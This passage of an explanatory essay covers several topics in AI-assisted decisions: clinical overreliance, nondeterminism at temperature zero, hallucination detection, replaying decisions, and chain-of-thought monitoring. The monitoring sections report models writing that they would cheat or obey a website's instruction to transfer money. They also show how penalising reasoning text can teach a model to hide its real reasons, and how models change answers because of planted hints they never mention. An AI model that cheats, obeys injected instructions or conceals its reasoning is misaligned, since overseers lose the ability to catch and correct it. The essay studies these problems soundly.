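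A reviewer can also commit to an answer before seeing the model's. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians testing another diagnostic system rarely switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, but were more likely to do so when the output came early. Everett and colleagues, however, found no significant difference in overall scores between consulting the model first and consulting it second. CORA's users all recorded an answer and then rated every source, yet they still abandoned 17 of 48 right answers. A bank that asks its loan officers to do the same should expect only partial protection against being misled by the model.

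The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. A loan officer who can accept a refusal with one click but has to write a page to reverse it has the same incentive to leave a wrong decision in place.

### Better answers and weaker review

CORA's citations were arguably a useful signal. When a majority of physicians judged at least one citation supportive, CORA was right 92.9 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent when they did not. In 144 decisions with supportive citations, either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first, and in 121 of these it was CORA. Physicians therefore had good reason to lean towards its answer in those cases. On this view, the larger problem is too little reliance, since physicians who saw no supportive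 citation rejected correct advice in 33 of 50 cases.

For a hospital that relies on physicians to catch the model's mistakes, the relevant data are the 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong. The physicians were right in 48 of these before seeing CORA's answers and in 31 afterwards. In the 644 decisions in which CORA was right, their accuracy rose from 73 to 90 per cent, and because these decisions were much more common, overall accuracy rose. The citations may have contributed to both changes, though the study cannot show how much.

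Both readings fit the data, and which matters more depends on the physician's role. CORA probably helps if the hospital wants better answers on average. But if the hospital presents the physician's approval as a safeguard against CORA's errors, it matters that physicians in this study also ended up wrong in two thirds of the cases where CORA was wrong.

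## One prompt run a thousand times at temperature zero

The physicians who used CORA saw one answer to each question and could not tell whether the system would have given the same one a minute later. Organisations that want repeatable answers usually lower the model's temperature, and many assume that at zero the answers will be identical. Giabbanelli (2026), in *A Guide to Large Language Models in Modeling and Simulation*, lists this assumption as a common misunderstanding about language models. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes the best-known test, in which the company's researchers sent one prompt to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

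### What the setting changes

Before a model outputs a token, its last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, z. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the temperature T is part of it:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … + exp(z_V / T)]

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only three, with scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.

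| Score | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 47% | 57% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 35% | 8% |
| 0 | 17% | 8% | 0.004% |

The gap of 0.5 between the top two scores makes the higher-scoring token 1.6 times as probable as the other at temperature 1, and 12 times as probable at 0.2. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and always takes the token with the highest score. Engineers call this greedy decoding. It involves no random draw, so in theory the same input always produces the same answer.

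Temperature affects only how the model chooses a token from its scores. A token that ranks first for a bad reason therefore still ranks first at every setting, and a lower temperature makes the model output it more often.

### Eighty accounts of Richard Feynman

Qwen3-235B answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long, and the most common version appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so answers that had split could not rejoin exactly. The larger group split again later.

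The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up very long lists of numbers, and a different order can slightly shift the scores it gives to tokens. If the top two tokens are almost tied, that shift is enough to change which one scores highest.

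The order varies mainly because the number of other requests on the server varies. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is, and the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes because that is faster. The loan officer's request could therefore get one answer on a busy Monday morning and another on a quiet Friday, though nothing in the file had changed. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable sequence in which a graphics processor finishes its thousands of small calculations, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that this explanation is mostly wrong. When its researchers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, they got exactly the same result each time.

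The researchers removed this effect by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the processor, to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version.

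Developers of serving software adopted the idea quickly. In the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. However, producing repeatable answers still slowed servers considerably. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a repeatable answer forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56 per cent.

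That slowdown has since shrunk. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed that many fast kernels already give the same result for any batch size, and that variation enters when the software switches between them. They fixed the choice of kernel in advance, and their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. They also found that, with standard settings and greedy decoding, a change in server load alone altered the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school-level maths problems, or 2.5 per cent.

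A "deterministic mode" may not always produce identical results. The server can also process a long prompt in pieces of different sizes, or reuse stored numbers from an earlier request, and both can change the rounding. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program, under such variations. On one small Google model, all four configurations produced mismatched scores. A mismatch in the last digits usually leaves the text unchanged, but a bank that promises its auditor identical answers would need to test its own combination of model and software.

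### Longer reasoning, more chances to diverge

Suppose a rounding difference changes the top token once in every 10,000 tokens. A 200-token answer then has a 2 per cent chance of diverging, while a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before answering has an 86 per cent chance.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that differed in the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of a small reasoning model varied with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The length of its answer to a given problem varied by about 9,200 tokens. For a non-reasoning model of the same size, the figures were 1.7 points and 211 tokens, although the researchers also limited that model to much shorter answers.

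In one example, two runs produced the same text until the model had to choose between "know" and "have". In one run "know" led by 49.75 to 43.91 per cent, and in the other "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64. Neither word has any mathematical content, but the rest of the solution followed from the choice. These runs used BF16, a common number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. When the researchers switched to FP32, which keeps about seven, the variation on the competition problems disappeared. FP32 needs more memory and computing time, so they also built a version that stores the weights in BF16 and calculates in FP32.

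### Drift in regulated work

Engineers in finance call changes between repeated answers "output drift". In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang and Wang found substantial inconsistency across 3.4 million outputs on financial questions, even with identical prompts.

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models 16 times on each of several banking tasks. The models used retrieval to answer questions from annual reports, and also wrote database queries. The table shows the percentage of identical outputs, counting any difference in wording as a change.

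| Model | Reports, T = 0 | Reports, T = 0.2 | Queries, T = 0 | Queries, T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 56.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Granite-3-8B | 100 | 87.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 | 56.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 31.3 |

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that larger models are less consistent and recommend models with seven or eight billion parameters for regulated work. The evidence is weak. Qwen3-235B is about twice as large as GPT-OSS-120B, yet it gave 1,000 identical answers after Thinking Machines Lab changed the kernels. GPT-OSS-120B is also a reasoning model, so it generated more tokens, any of which could differ between runs. A bank that followed the recommendation might give up a more capable model because of a fault in the serving software.

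The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026). Suzuki asked models whether public documents on blood glucose meters met requirements from US guidance. Each answer contained a label such as "Satisfied", a reason and quoted evidence. Suzuki tested seven commercial models, each through two services, and sent each of 70 prompts five times a day on two consecutive days. The label changed for at least one prompt in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and service. The table shows selected results from the first day, including those for an open model that Suzuki ran with batch-invariant kernels.

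| Model and service | Request for temperature zero | Prompts with changed label | With changed evidence | With any change in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Rejected | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI | Rejected | 14 | 20 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | Rejected | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic | Applied | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon | Applied | 0 | 1 | 2 |
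| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google | Ignored | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, own server | Applied | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One requirement called for at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level on each. In one of five runs, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a study with ten meters and returned "Satisfied". In another, it cited a different study in the same document and returned "Not satisfied". The other three runs returned "Cannot determine". A reviewer shown any one of these answers would also have seen a reason and a real quotation for it.

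In most cases the evidence changed more often than the label, so the same label can rest on different passages from one run to the next. A short test can also miss changes in the labels. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels all day, but one or two changed overnight, although the model's name stayed the same. Five identical answers are weak evidence of stability, because they rule out only a chance of change above 45 per cent per run.

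When Suzuki turned off reasoning in GPT-6 Luna, the number of prompts with a changed label rose from 14 to 42. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that long reasoning multiplies small differences, because the two studies measured different things. Luna was sampling at random, and reasoning may have led many differently worded attempts to the same label.

Models that use tools can also reach the same decision through different steps. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented compliance and data-quality cases. On average, 94 to 95 per cent of runs gave the most common decision for their case, but only 45 to 52 per cent followed the most common sequence of tool calls and inputs. With three runs per case, the lowest possible figure is 33 per cent. In one case, all three runs used the same four tools in the same order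 and all made the same decision, to escalate the problem to a person. However, one run had searched the history of earlier repairs with a different phrase and found nothing, while the others found a record of 50 similar cases.

### A setting that is disappearing

Many current reasoning models no longer let users choose a temperature. In Suzuki's tests in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected the setting, and according to Google's documentation, it has no effect on the two Gemini models. Of the seven commercial models, only the older Claude Haiku 4.5 applied it. Organisations that run an open model on their own servers can still set the temperature.

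A temperature setting of zero can also be ignored without warning. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, states that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts a temperature, and that requests that include one will succeed but the setting will have no effect. A bank could send its loan files through such a service for a year and wrongly believe that chance played no part in the answers.

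Logs can wrongly show that a model ran at temperature zero. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, found that the logs of one set of experiments listed a temperature of zero for Claude models, although the software had never sent the setting. An auditor therefore needs the request as the provider received it and any response showing which settings applied.

### Repeatable errors and hidden doubt

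If the bank fixed all of this, it could run the courier's loan application 1,000 times and get the same refusal with the same false sentence about her debts, without getting any closer to knowing the real reason. Qin and colleagues formally define a system as deterministic if the same prompt and settings always produce the same scores and tokens, even if the model should have produced different ones.

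Engineers can find and correct repeatable errors more easily than intermittent ones, but repeatable errors also affect everyone in the same position. If a model running at a higher temperature wrongly refuses self-employed applicants with a guarantor 60 per cent of the time, some of them will still get their loans, whereas at temperature zero it could refuse them all.

Low temperature also hides how uncertain the model is. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model refuses applicant A in 93 per cent of runs and applicant B in 60 per cent, and approves them in the rest. A reviewer who repeated the runs would soon see the difference. At temperature 0.2, B's chance of refusal rises to 88 per cent, and at zero the model refuses both applicants every time.

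The answer at temperature zero may not be the one the model gives most often when sampled. Suppose the model writes a short analysis first and opens with the courier's income 40 per cent of the time, her trading history 35 per cent and the missing guarantor 25 per cent. If the opening about income leads to approval and the others lead to refusal, the model refuses her in 60 per cent of sampled runs. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable opening, income, and approves her. One remedy is to sample several chains of thought and take the most frequent final answer, which *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) describes as a common way to improve reasoning.

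*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference altogether, on the ground that a model's behaviour is a distribution, which a single fixed answer hides. This is a good argument against relying on temperature zero, but a weaker one against repeatable computation. Software picks its "random" tokens using a sequence of numbers determined by a starting value, the seed. If the bank uses batch-invariant kernels and records the seeds, it can sample 20 different answers at temperature 1 and later reproduce all 20 exactly.

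### Using the spread to find invented claims

Semantic entropy turns the variation between answers into a warning. Farquhar and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect claims that a model has made up. The software asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. As *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) explains, two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model judges. "Two years" and "24 months" therefore count as one answer. If a share pₖ of the answers falls into group k, the version in *HalluScan* (2026) calculates:

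H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_M log p_M)

where M is the number of groups. Suppose the bank forgets to attach its lending policy and asks a model ten times how long a self-employed applicant must have traded.

| Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten say 24 months | 0 |
| Eight say 24 months, two say 12 | 0.50 |
| Four say 24 months, three say 12, three say 36 | 1.09 |
| Ten say 36 months | 0 |

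The third row should prompt the officer to look up the policy, because the model seems to be guessing. The fourth row shows the method's main weakness, since all ten answers are wrong but the score is as low as it would be for ten right ones. The answers are wrong perhaps because most banks in the training data had a 36-month rule.

The method needs a temperature above zero, since ten copies of one greedy answer always score 0. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes sampling at a high temperature to encourage variety. Reasoning models that do not accept a temperature setting still vary their answers by default, so the method can be applied to them, but users cannot adjust the amount of variation. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) instead trains the model to give more varied answers.

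Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports that methods based on it usually sample five or ten answers per question, but ranks them among the best on several benchmarks. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* warns that semantic entropy alone is unreliable, because small disturbances to a model can shift the probabilities of its answers.

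Two long answers can agree on nine points and differ on the tenth, so *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores each claim separately. It checks whether each of 25 fresh answers supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. A reviewer could use the scores to decide which sentence to check first. However, a true detail that only half of the answers mention would also get a high score, so a high score is a reason to check a claim, not to reject it.

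### Replaying a contested decision

If the courier challenges her refusal six months later, the bank can run her file again. If the output exactly matches the stored one, the bank has good evidence that its record is genuine and that this model, with these documents and instructions, produces this recommendation. An auditor can also see the passages and the prompt as they were at the time. Suzuki built a system that can rerun every stage in this way, from reading scanned pages to writing the assessment. It reproduced all 776 assessments in the main test after interruptions, in a different order, on a later day and on another machine with the same type of graphics processor. In a separate test, batch-invariant kernels made the model about 18 per cent slower.

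On a different type of processor, 34 of the 776 labels changed. The bank therefore has to record the hardware and software settings as well as the model's name, and may also have to keep the equipment. Suzuki points out that manufacturers must keep technical documentation on medical devices for at least ten years, while providers withdraw hosted models at a few months' notice. Once a provider withdraws a model, only its stored output remains.

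The result of a rerun also depends on outside data. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the model consults its tools again, from a replay, which reuses the tools' original responses. By the time of the courier's complaint, her late credit-card payment may have dropped off her credit record. A live rerun would show how the bank would treat her now, but to examine the original refusal, the bank needs the record as it stood then.

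Once a replay is exact, the officer can change one fact and attribute any difference in the output to that change. The test of the courier's file took 20 runs for each of four versions because the answers varied. With deterministic software and temperature zero, four runs would be enough. Engineers can use the same method to compare two versions of a model, a prompt or a policy, and list every applicant whose recommendation changed.

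At temperature zero, this test takes fewer runs but is less sensitive. Suppose changing the applicant's trade from courier to florist lowered refusals from 19 in 20 to 11 in 20 when the officer sampled at a higher temperature. The model would be relying heavily on a factor that the bank's policy doesn't mention. At temperature zero it would refuse both applicants, because refusal is still the more probable answer, and the officer would conclude that the trade made no difference. To find such a factor, she has to sample repeatedly at a higher temperature and record the seeds so that others can check her count.

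## The proposal to read the chain of thought

The loan officer can rerun the courier's application with altered facts to find out which facts matter, but this doesn't show her what steps the model took between the file and the refusal. The other remedies don't show her those steps either. Retrieval shows her which documents the model received, fine-tuning gives its reasons a suitable form, and a low temperature makes its recommendation easier to repeat. A reasoning model writes intermediate text before it answers, sometimes tens of thousands of tokens. If the answer depends on that text, a reviewer can follow the reasoning from evidence to conclusion and find where it went wrong.

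When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it wrote that the chain of thought, if faithful and legible, "allows us to 'read the mind' of the model". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents reasoning models as changing the "black box" problem, in which people see a model's output but cannot understand the process behind it.

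### From a prompt to a training method

Written reasoning began as a way to get better answers. In 2022, researchers at Google Brain and the University of Tokyo found that adding "Let's think step by step" before a model's answer raised scores on mathematics tests by as much as 340 per cent. The instruction works because a model that has written "€640 + €365 = €1,005" can use the total to calculate the courier's debt payments as a share of her income. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, traces the idea from the 2022 experiment to o1.

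Developers had trained those earlier models to produce text that people would rate as helpful and harmless. The same training shaped any reasoning the models wrote on request, which limits how far a reader can trust that reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues make this point in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with 41 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They argue that reasoning models are different because of how developers train them.

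That training relies heavily on problems whose answers software can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing a chain of thought and then an answer. As in the second stage of LEXMA's training, the software scores only the answer, but a good score reinforces the reasoning too. Suppose a model gets a long calculation right in three attempts out of ten, and in those three it checked its first result and found a mistake. Training will make such checks more common, although nobody wrote an example of one or set a reward for it.

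Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Training shapes both indirectly, by rewarding the good answers they help produce. The chain of thought can therefore contain things, such as an intention to cheat, that would lower the model's reward if they appeared in the answer.

### Why developers usually don't grade the text

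A developer could also score the reasoning, for example on whether its steps are valid, whether it is brief or whether it avoids offensive language. Researchers call this process supervision. ReFIne used a mild form of it by rewarding a model for referring back to its own list of facts.

In an invented case that illustrates the risk, a bank notices that its model sometimes writes that courier work is a risky trade, so it subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the reasoning mentions the applicant's trade. Three attempts at one file all reach the decision that earns 1 point.

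| Attempt | Reward for the decision alone | Reward with the penalty | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the trade and mentions it | 1 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| Relies on the trade without mentioning it | 1 | 1 | +0.17 |
| Ignores the trade | 1 | 1 | +0.17 |

The model can avoid the penalty equally well by leaving the trade out of its decision or by leaving it out of the text alone. If the trade also helps to predict which decisions earn a reward, using it without mentioning it will earn more reward over many files. Without the penalty, the model might still rely on the trade, but an officer could at least read about it.

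For this reason the Frontier Model Forum advises developers, all else being equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". Neither the Forum nor Korbak and colleagues treat this as an absolute rule, because grading the steps might teach a model to reason more safely, or help with tasks whose answers are hard to evaluate. Training can still affect reasoning that isn't graded. The same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a reward for agreeable answers can make the reasoning more agreeable too. If the people who rate answers can also see the reasoning, it may influence their ratings.

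### Written text as working memory

Korbak and colleagues base their main argument on the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes numbers upwards through a fixed stack of layers. At each layer, a token can draw on earlier tokens' numbers, but only those from the layer below. In a model with 100 layers, later tokens can use a result that first appears at layer 90 only from layer 91 upwards, which leaves ten layers to work on it. To process that result through all 100 layers, the model has to write it as a token, which enters the first layer as input.

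If a transformer with about 100 layers writes no reasoning before its answer, the first token of the answer can depend on at most about 100 sequential steps of computation, one per layer, however long the input is. If the model first writes 50 tokens of reasoning, the maximum rises to about 5,000 steps. Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, which they call the necessity to think out loud.

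Korbak and colleagues add that people can by default understand the text. This is an observation about current models and doesn't follow from their design. A model could use ordinary words as a private code, but its training on human writing gives it a strong tendency to use them in their usual sense. The argument also establishes only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. A model could write out an innocent part and carry out another part in its activations. Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor reasoning this way fragile, since new designs or training methods could end it.

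The courier's application is not a hard task in this sense, because it takes only an addition, a division and a few comparisons, which a large model could probably do without writing anything. The model may still write the steps down, as reasoning models often do even when they don't have to. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud. They regard it as less robust than necessity because, for instance, a penalty on long reasoning could lead a model to skip important steps. They don't know how much of the useful text in existing examples comes from necessity and how much from propensity. A loan officer would mostly be relying on propensity, whereas necessity might give more help to a physician whose model had to reconcile years of test results.

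### Catching misconduct and checking a decision

Korbak and colleagues mainly want to use the chain of thought for automated monitoring. Another program reads it and flags suspicious cases, and the system can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely. Models that cheated or followed a malicious instruction have often written that they were doing so, in phrases such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Monitors that read this text can catch misconduct that monitors of actions alone would miss.

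A monitor can be useful to a developer even if it often fails. If an agent cheats in 1,000 runs and the monitor catches 600 of them, the developer learns that the agent cheats and can change its training. A loan officer, however, has to judge a single file. If chains of thought leave out the real reason in 400 cases out of 1,000, she can't tell whether hers is one of the 400. False alarms are also less of a problem for a monitor, because software can often have the model try again, while the officer has to spend time on each one. Korbak and colleagues themselves warn that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety when the task didn't require written reasoning.

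However, the working-memory argument applies no matter who reads the text. Developers already read chains of thought to find out whether a test result came from a software bug or a memorised answer, which is close to what a reviewer does. Ordinary mistakes may be easier to find than misconduct, because training rewards a model less for hiding a misread figure than for hiding an attempt to cheat.

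### What a trace adds to the courier's file

Suppose the bank switches to a reasoning model, and it also refuses the courier on the ground that debt payments would take too large a share of her income. This time the officer can read the chain of thought, and three passages in it, also invented for this example, help her.

| Passage in the chain of thought | What the officer learns |
|---|---|
| "Net income is €2,090, so payments of €1,005 come to 48 per cent, above the 40 per cent limit." | The model misread a figure. The income is €2,900 and the share is 35 per cent. |
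| "There is no guarantor form in the file, so I assume nobody is willing to sign." | The model made an assumption, and she can settle it by asking the courier. |
| "Approval subject to a guarantor would fit the policy, but I can only answer 'approve' or 'refuse'." | The model rejected an alternative that the bank is free to offer. |

Once she corrects the income, the stated reason no longer holds. The policy still requires a refusal unless a guarantor signs, so the decision now depends on the assumption in the second passage. The other remedies would have helped less. A citation would have pointed to a bank statement with the correct income, but the officer would still have had to notice that the model had misread it. At temperature zero, the model would probably have misread it every time.

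She can check all three passages against the file and the policy without trusting the model. But a model can write a step and then not use it, as experiments with hidden hints have shown, so she needs more evidence before telling the courier that the misreading caused the refusal. Korbak and colleagues suggest altering the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. If the bank ran an open model on its own servers, it could replace €2,090 with €2,900, delete everything after that line and let the model continue. If the model still gave debt as its reason for refusing, the refusal probably didn't depend on the calculation.

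### Chalmers on thinking out loud

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) compares a chain of thought to people thinking out loud, which often, but not always, gives some insight into how they reason. His larger aim is "thought logging", a running record of what an AI system treats as true, what it considers probable and what its goals are.

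One of Chalmers's examples is about loans. A system may represent the fact that lenders often refuse members of some group, or it may have the goal of refusing them. A researcher who looked inside a bank's model and found the concepts "courier" and "refuse" active together could not tell which. A sentence could show which, because it states a claim or a goal in ordinary language. Chalmers calls such text "pre-interpreted", and this is an advantage over methods that start from a model's internal numbers.

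He considers unfaithfulness the most important limitation, and expects chains of thought to omit much of what happens inside a model. He also points out that if a system doesn't use a chain of thought to reach its answers, any chain people get it to produce plays no part in how it works. The same is true of the reply the officer gets if she asks "Why did you refuse?" after the decision, even if it looks like a chain of thought.

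### What providers return

The officer can read the original reasoning text only if the bank's provider returns it. In late 2026, the main American providers do not return it for the models they host. OpenAI states in its guide to models such as GPT-6.2 Astra that its programming interface does not return the reasoning text, although customers pay for the reasoning tokens. An earlier version of the guide, *Reasoning models*, which covers GPT-5.5, describes a summary that customers can request. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought and that a different model writes the summary. Google also offers only summaries, according to its documentation for the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models. The V4 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek return the chain of thought itself alongside the answer, as its *Thinking Mode* shows.

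| Provider and model | Original chain of thought | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Withheld | On request |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Withheld, except as an encrypted copy | On request |
| Google, Gemini 3 series | Withheld | On request |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Returned by default | Not needed |

A bank that runs an open model itself has the original chain of thought. This is true of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends a format for passing the text on.

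If the bank's engineers never request summaries, the officer gets no summary of the reasoning. Anthropic's newer models leave the summary field empty by default. McCanna, who writes a technical blog, looked for the reasoning in the session logs of Anthropic's coding tool and found a 600-character signature but no text. He advises people to know this "before you promise anyone an audit trail".

Access to models' full reasoning has narrowed since early 2025. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Google replaced the raw reasoning in AI Studio, its website for developers, with summaries. Developers complained in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's forum, and Google conceded in its reply that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed for "validating Gemini's assumptions".

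### What a summary can lose

Summaries vary in how much a reader can check. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary keeps every division (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21), so a reader can confirm that the answer is 21. OpenAI's sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, describes Paris as well known and mentions possibly adding a hint of its charm to the answer, which leaves a reader nothing to check except the answer.

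A summary of the courier's trace might state that the model compared her debt payments with her income, found them above the limit and considered the guarantor rule. This would be accurate, but it would omit the figure of €2,090, the assumption and the rejected alternative. The officer would have only a longer version of the original sentence about debt. The officer could find out how much reasoning was hidden, because providers report the number of reasoning tokens. In one of OpenAI's examples, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning that the customer paid for but could not read.

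The bank also cannot run the editing test on a hosted model that hides its reasoning. Anthropic requires customers who send reasoning back in the middle of a task to return it unchanged. On some newer models, Anthropic may also refuse requests to copy the internal reasoning into the answer. The officer can still change facts in the file and start again, because that test needs no access to the reasoning.

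### Reasons for withholding the text

Providers' most concrete reason is distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company encrypts reasoning to prevent this, and describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts. A model trained this way could acquire dangerous abilities without Anthropic's safeguards. According to a copy of DeepSeek's 2025 guide, the company took the opposite position and told users they could "view, display, and distill" its model's reasoning.

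Safety is another reason not to show users the full reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* states that users see reasoning only in summarised form "for safety". Reasoning that isn't graded in training can contain material that a company would never allow in an answer. If the public could read it, the company would be pressed to train it to look respectable, which might destroy its value as evidence. Because of this risk, Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation for or against showing the text to users. The Frontier Model Forum goes further and declines to recommend public disclosure.

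Google gave a more ordinary explanation in *Massive Regression*, saying that very few users of its Gemini app read the raw reasoning and that the product is better without it. That may well be right for an app, but it has little bearing on a bank, where someone may need to read a single trace closely.

### Access for auditors

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes different levels of access for different readers. Companies that use AI in critical applications would get full reasoning traces, researchers would get enough data to test methods of interpretation, and regulators would be able to audit decisions made by high-risk systems. The post argues that outsiders have few ways to check whether a summary matches the full trace, or whether the trace matches what the model did, and that they can't develop better ones without the traces.

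The providers' objections to publication are weaker against this proposal. An auditor bound by confidentiality who reads 200 loan files is unlikely to supply a rival with training data. Access for every business customer is harder to defend, since Anthropic's account of fake customers shows how difficult it can be to know who is asking. Developers would also feel less pressure to clean up the text if few people saw it, but some pressure would remain. If courts began to use traces as evidence against banks, banks would prefer models whose traces read well, and developers would have a commercial reason to supply them. An auditor would therefore need to know whether the developer had graded the reasoning during training. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers test how well their models' reasoning can be monitored and publish the results when they release a model. Those results would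 help an auditor decide how much weight to give the reasoning.

With each block of reasoning, Anthropic's customers already receive an encrypted copy of the full text, which only Anthropic can decrypt. The bank could store this copy in the courier's file, and if she contested the refusal, a data protection authority or a court could ask Anthropic to decrypt it. This would resemble the procedure for trade secrets that the Court of Justice set out in CK's case. Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe such a service, and the company would have to keep its keys for as long as anyone could challenge the decision.

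## Hidden hints: does the written reasoning name what changed the answer?

A loan officer who has a model's full chain of thought can check every step in it, but not a factor that influenced the model and never appeared in the text. To measure how often such omissions happen, researchers plant a hint. They ask a model the same question with and without the hint, select the cases in which it changed the answer, and count how often the written reasoning mentions it.

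This research began with two papers from 2023. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues biased the prompts of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, for example by ordering the options in sample questions so that the correct one was always A. The models then often chose A on the real question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and that the models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning by cutting it short, paraphrasing it or inserting mistakes. The answer depended on the written reasoning much more on some tasks than on others.

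### Anthropic's experiment

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, later repeated the experiment on other models and sets out the procedure:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to one of the options.
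3. The researchers keep the case only if the model has switched to the hinted option.
4. Another language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example from a similar test. A Qwen reasoning model had to say which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash, and it correctly chose the Mississippian. When the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured the Hohokam, the model switched to that answer. In one response it wrote that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another it said only that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds. Only the first response counts as faithful, although a reader who knows no archaeology would probably find the second more convincing.

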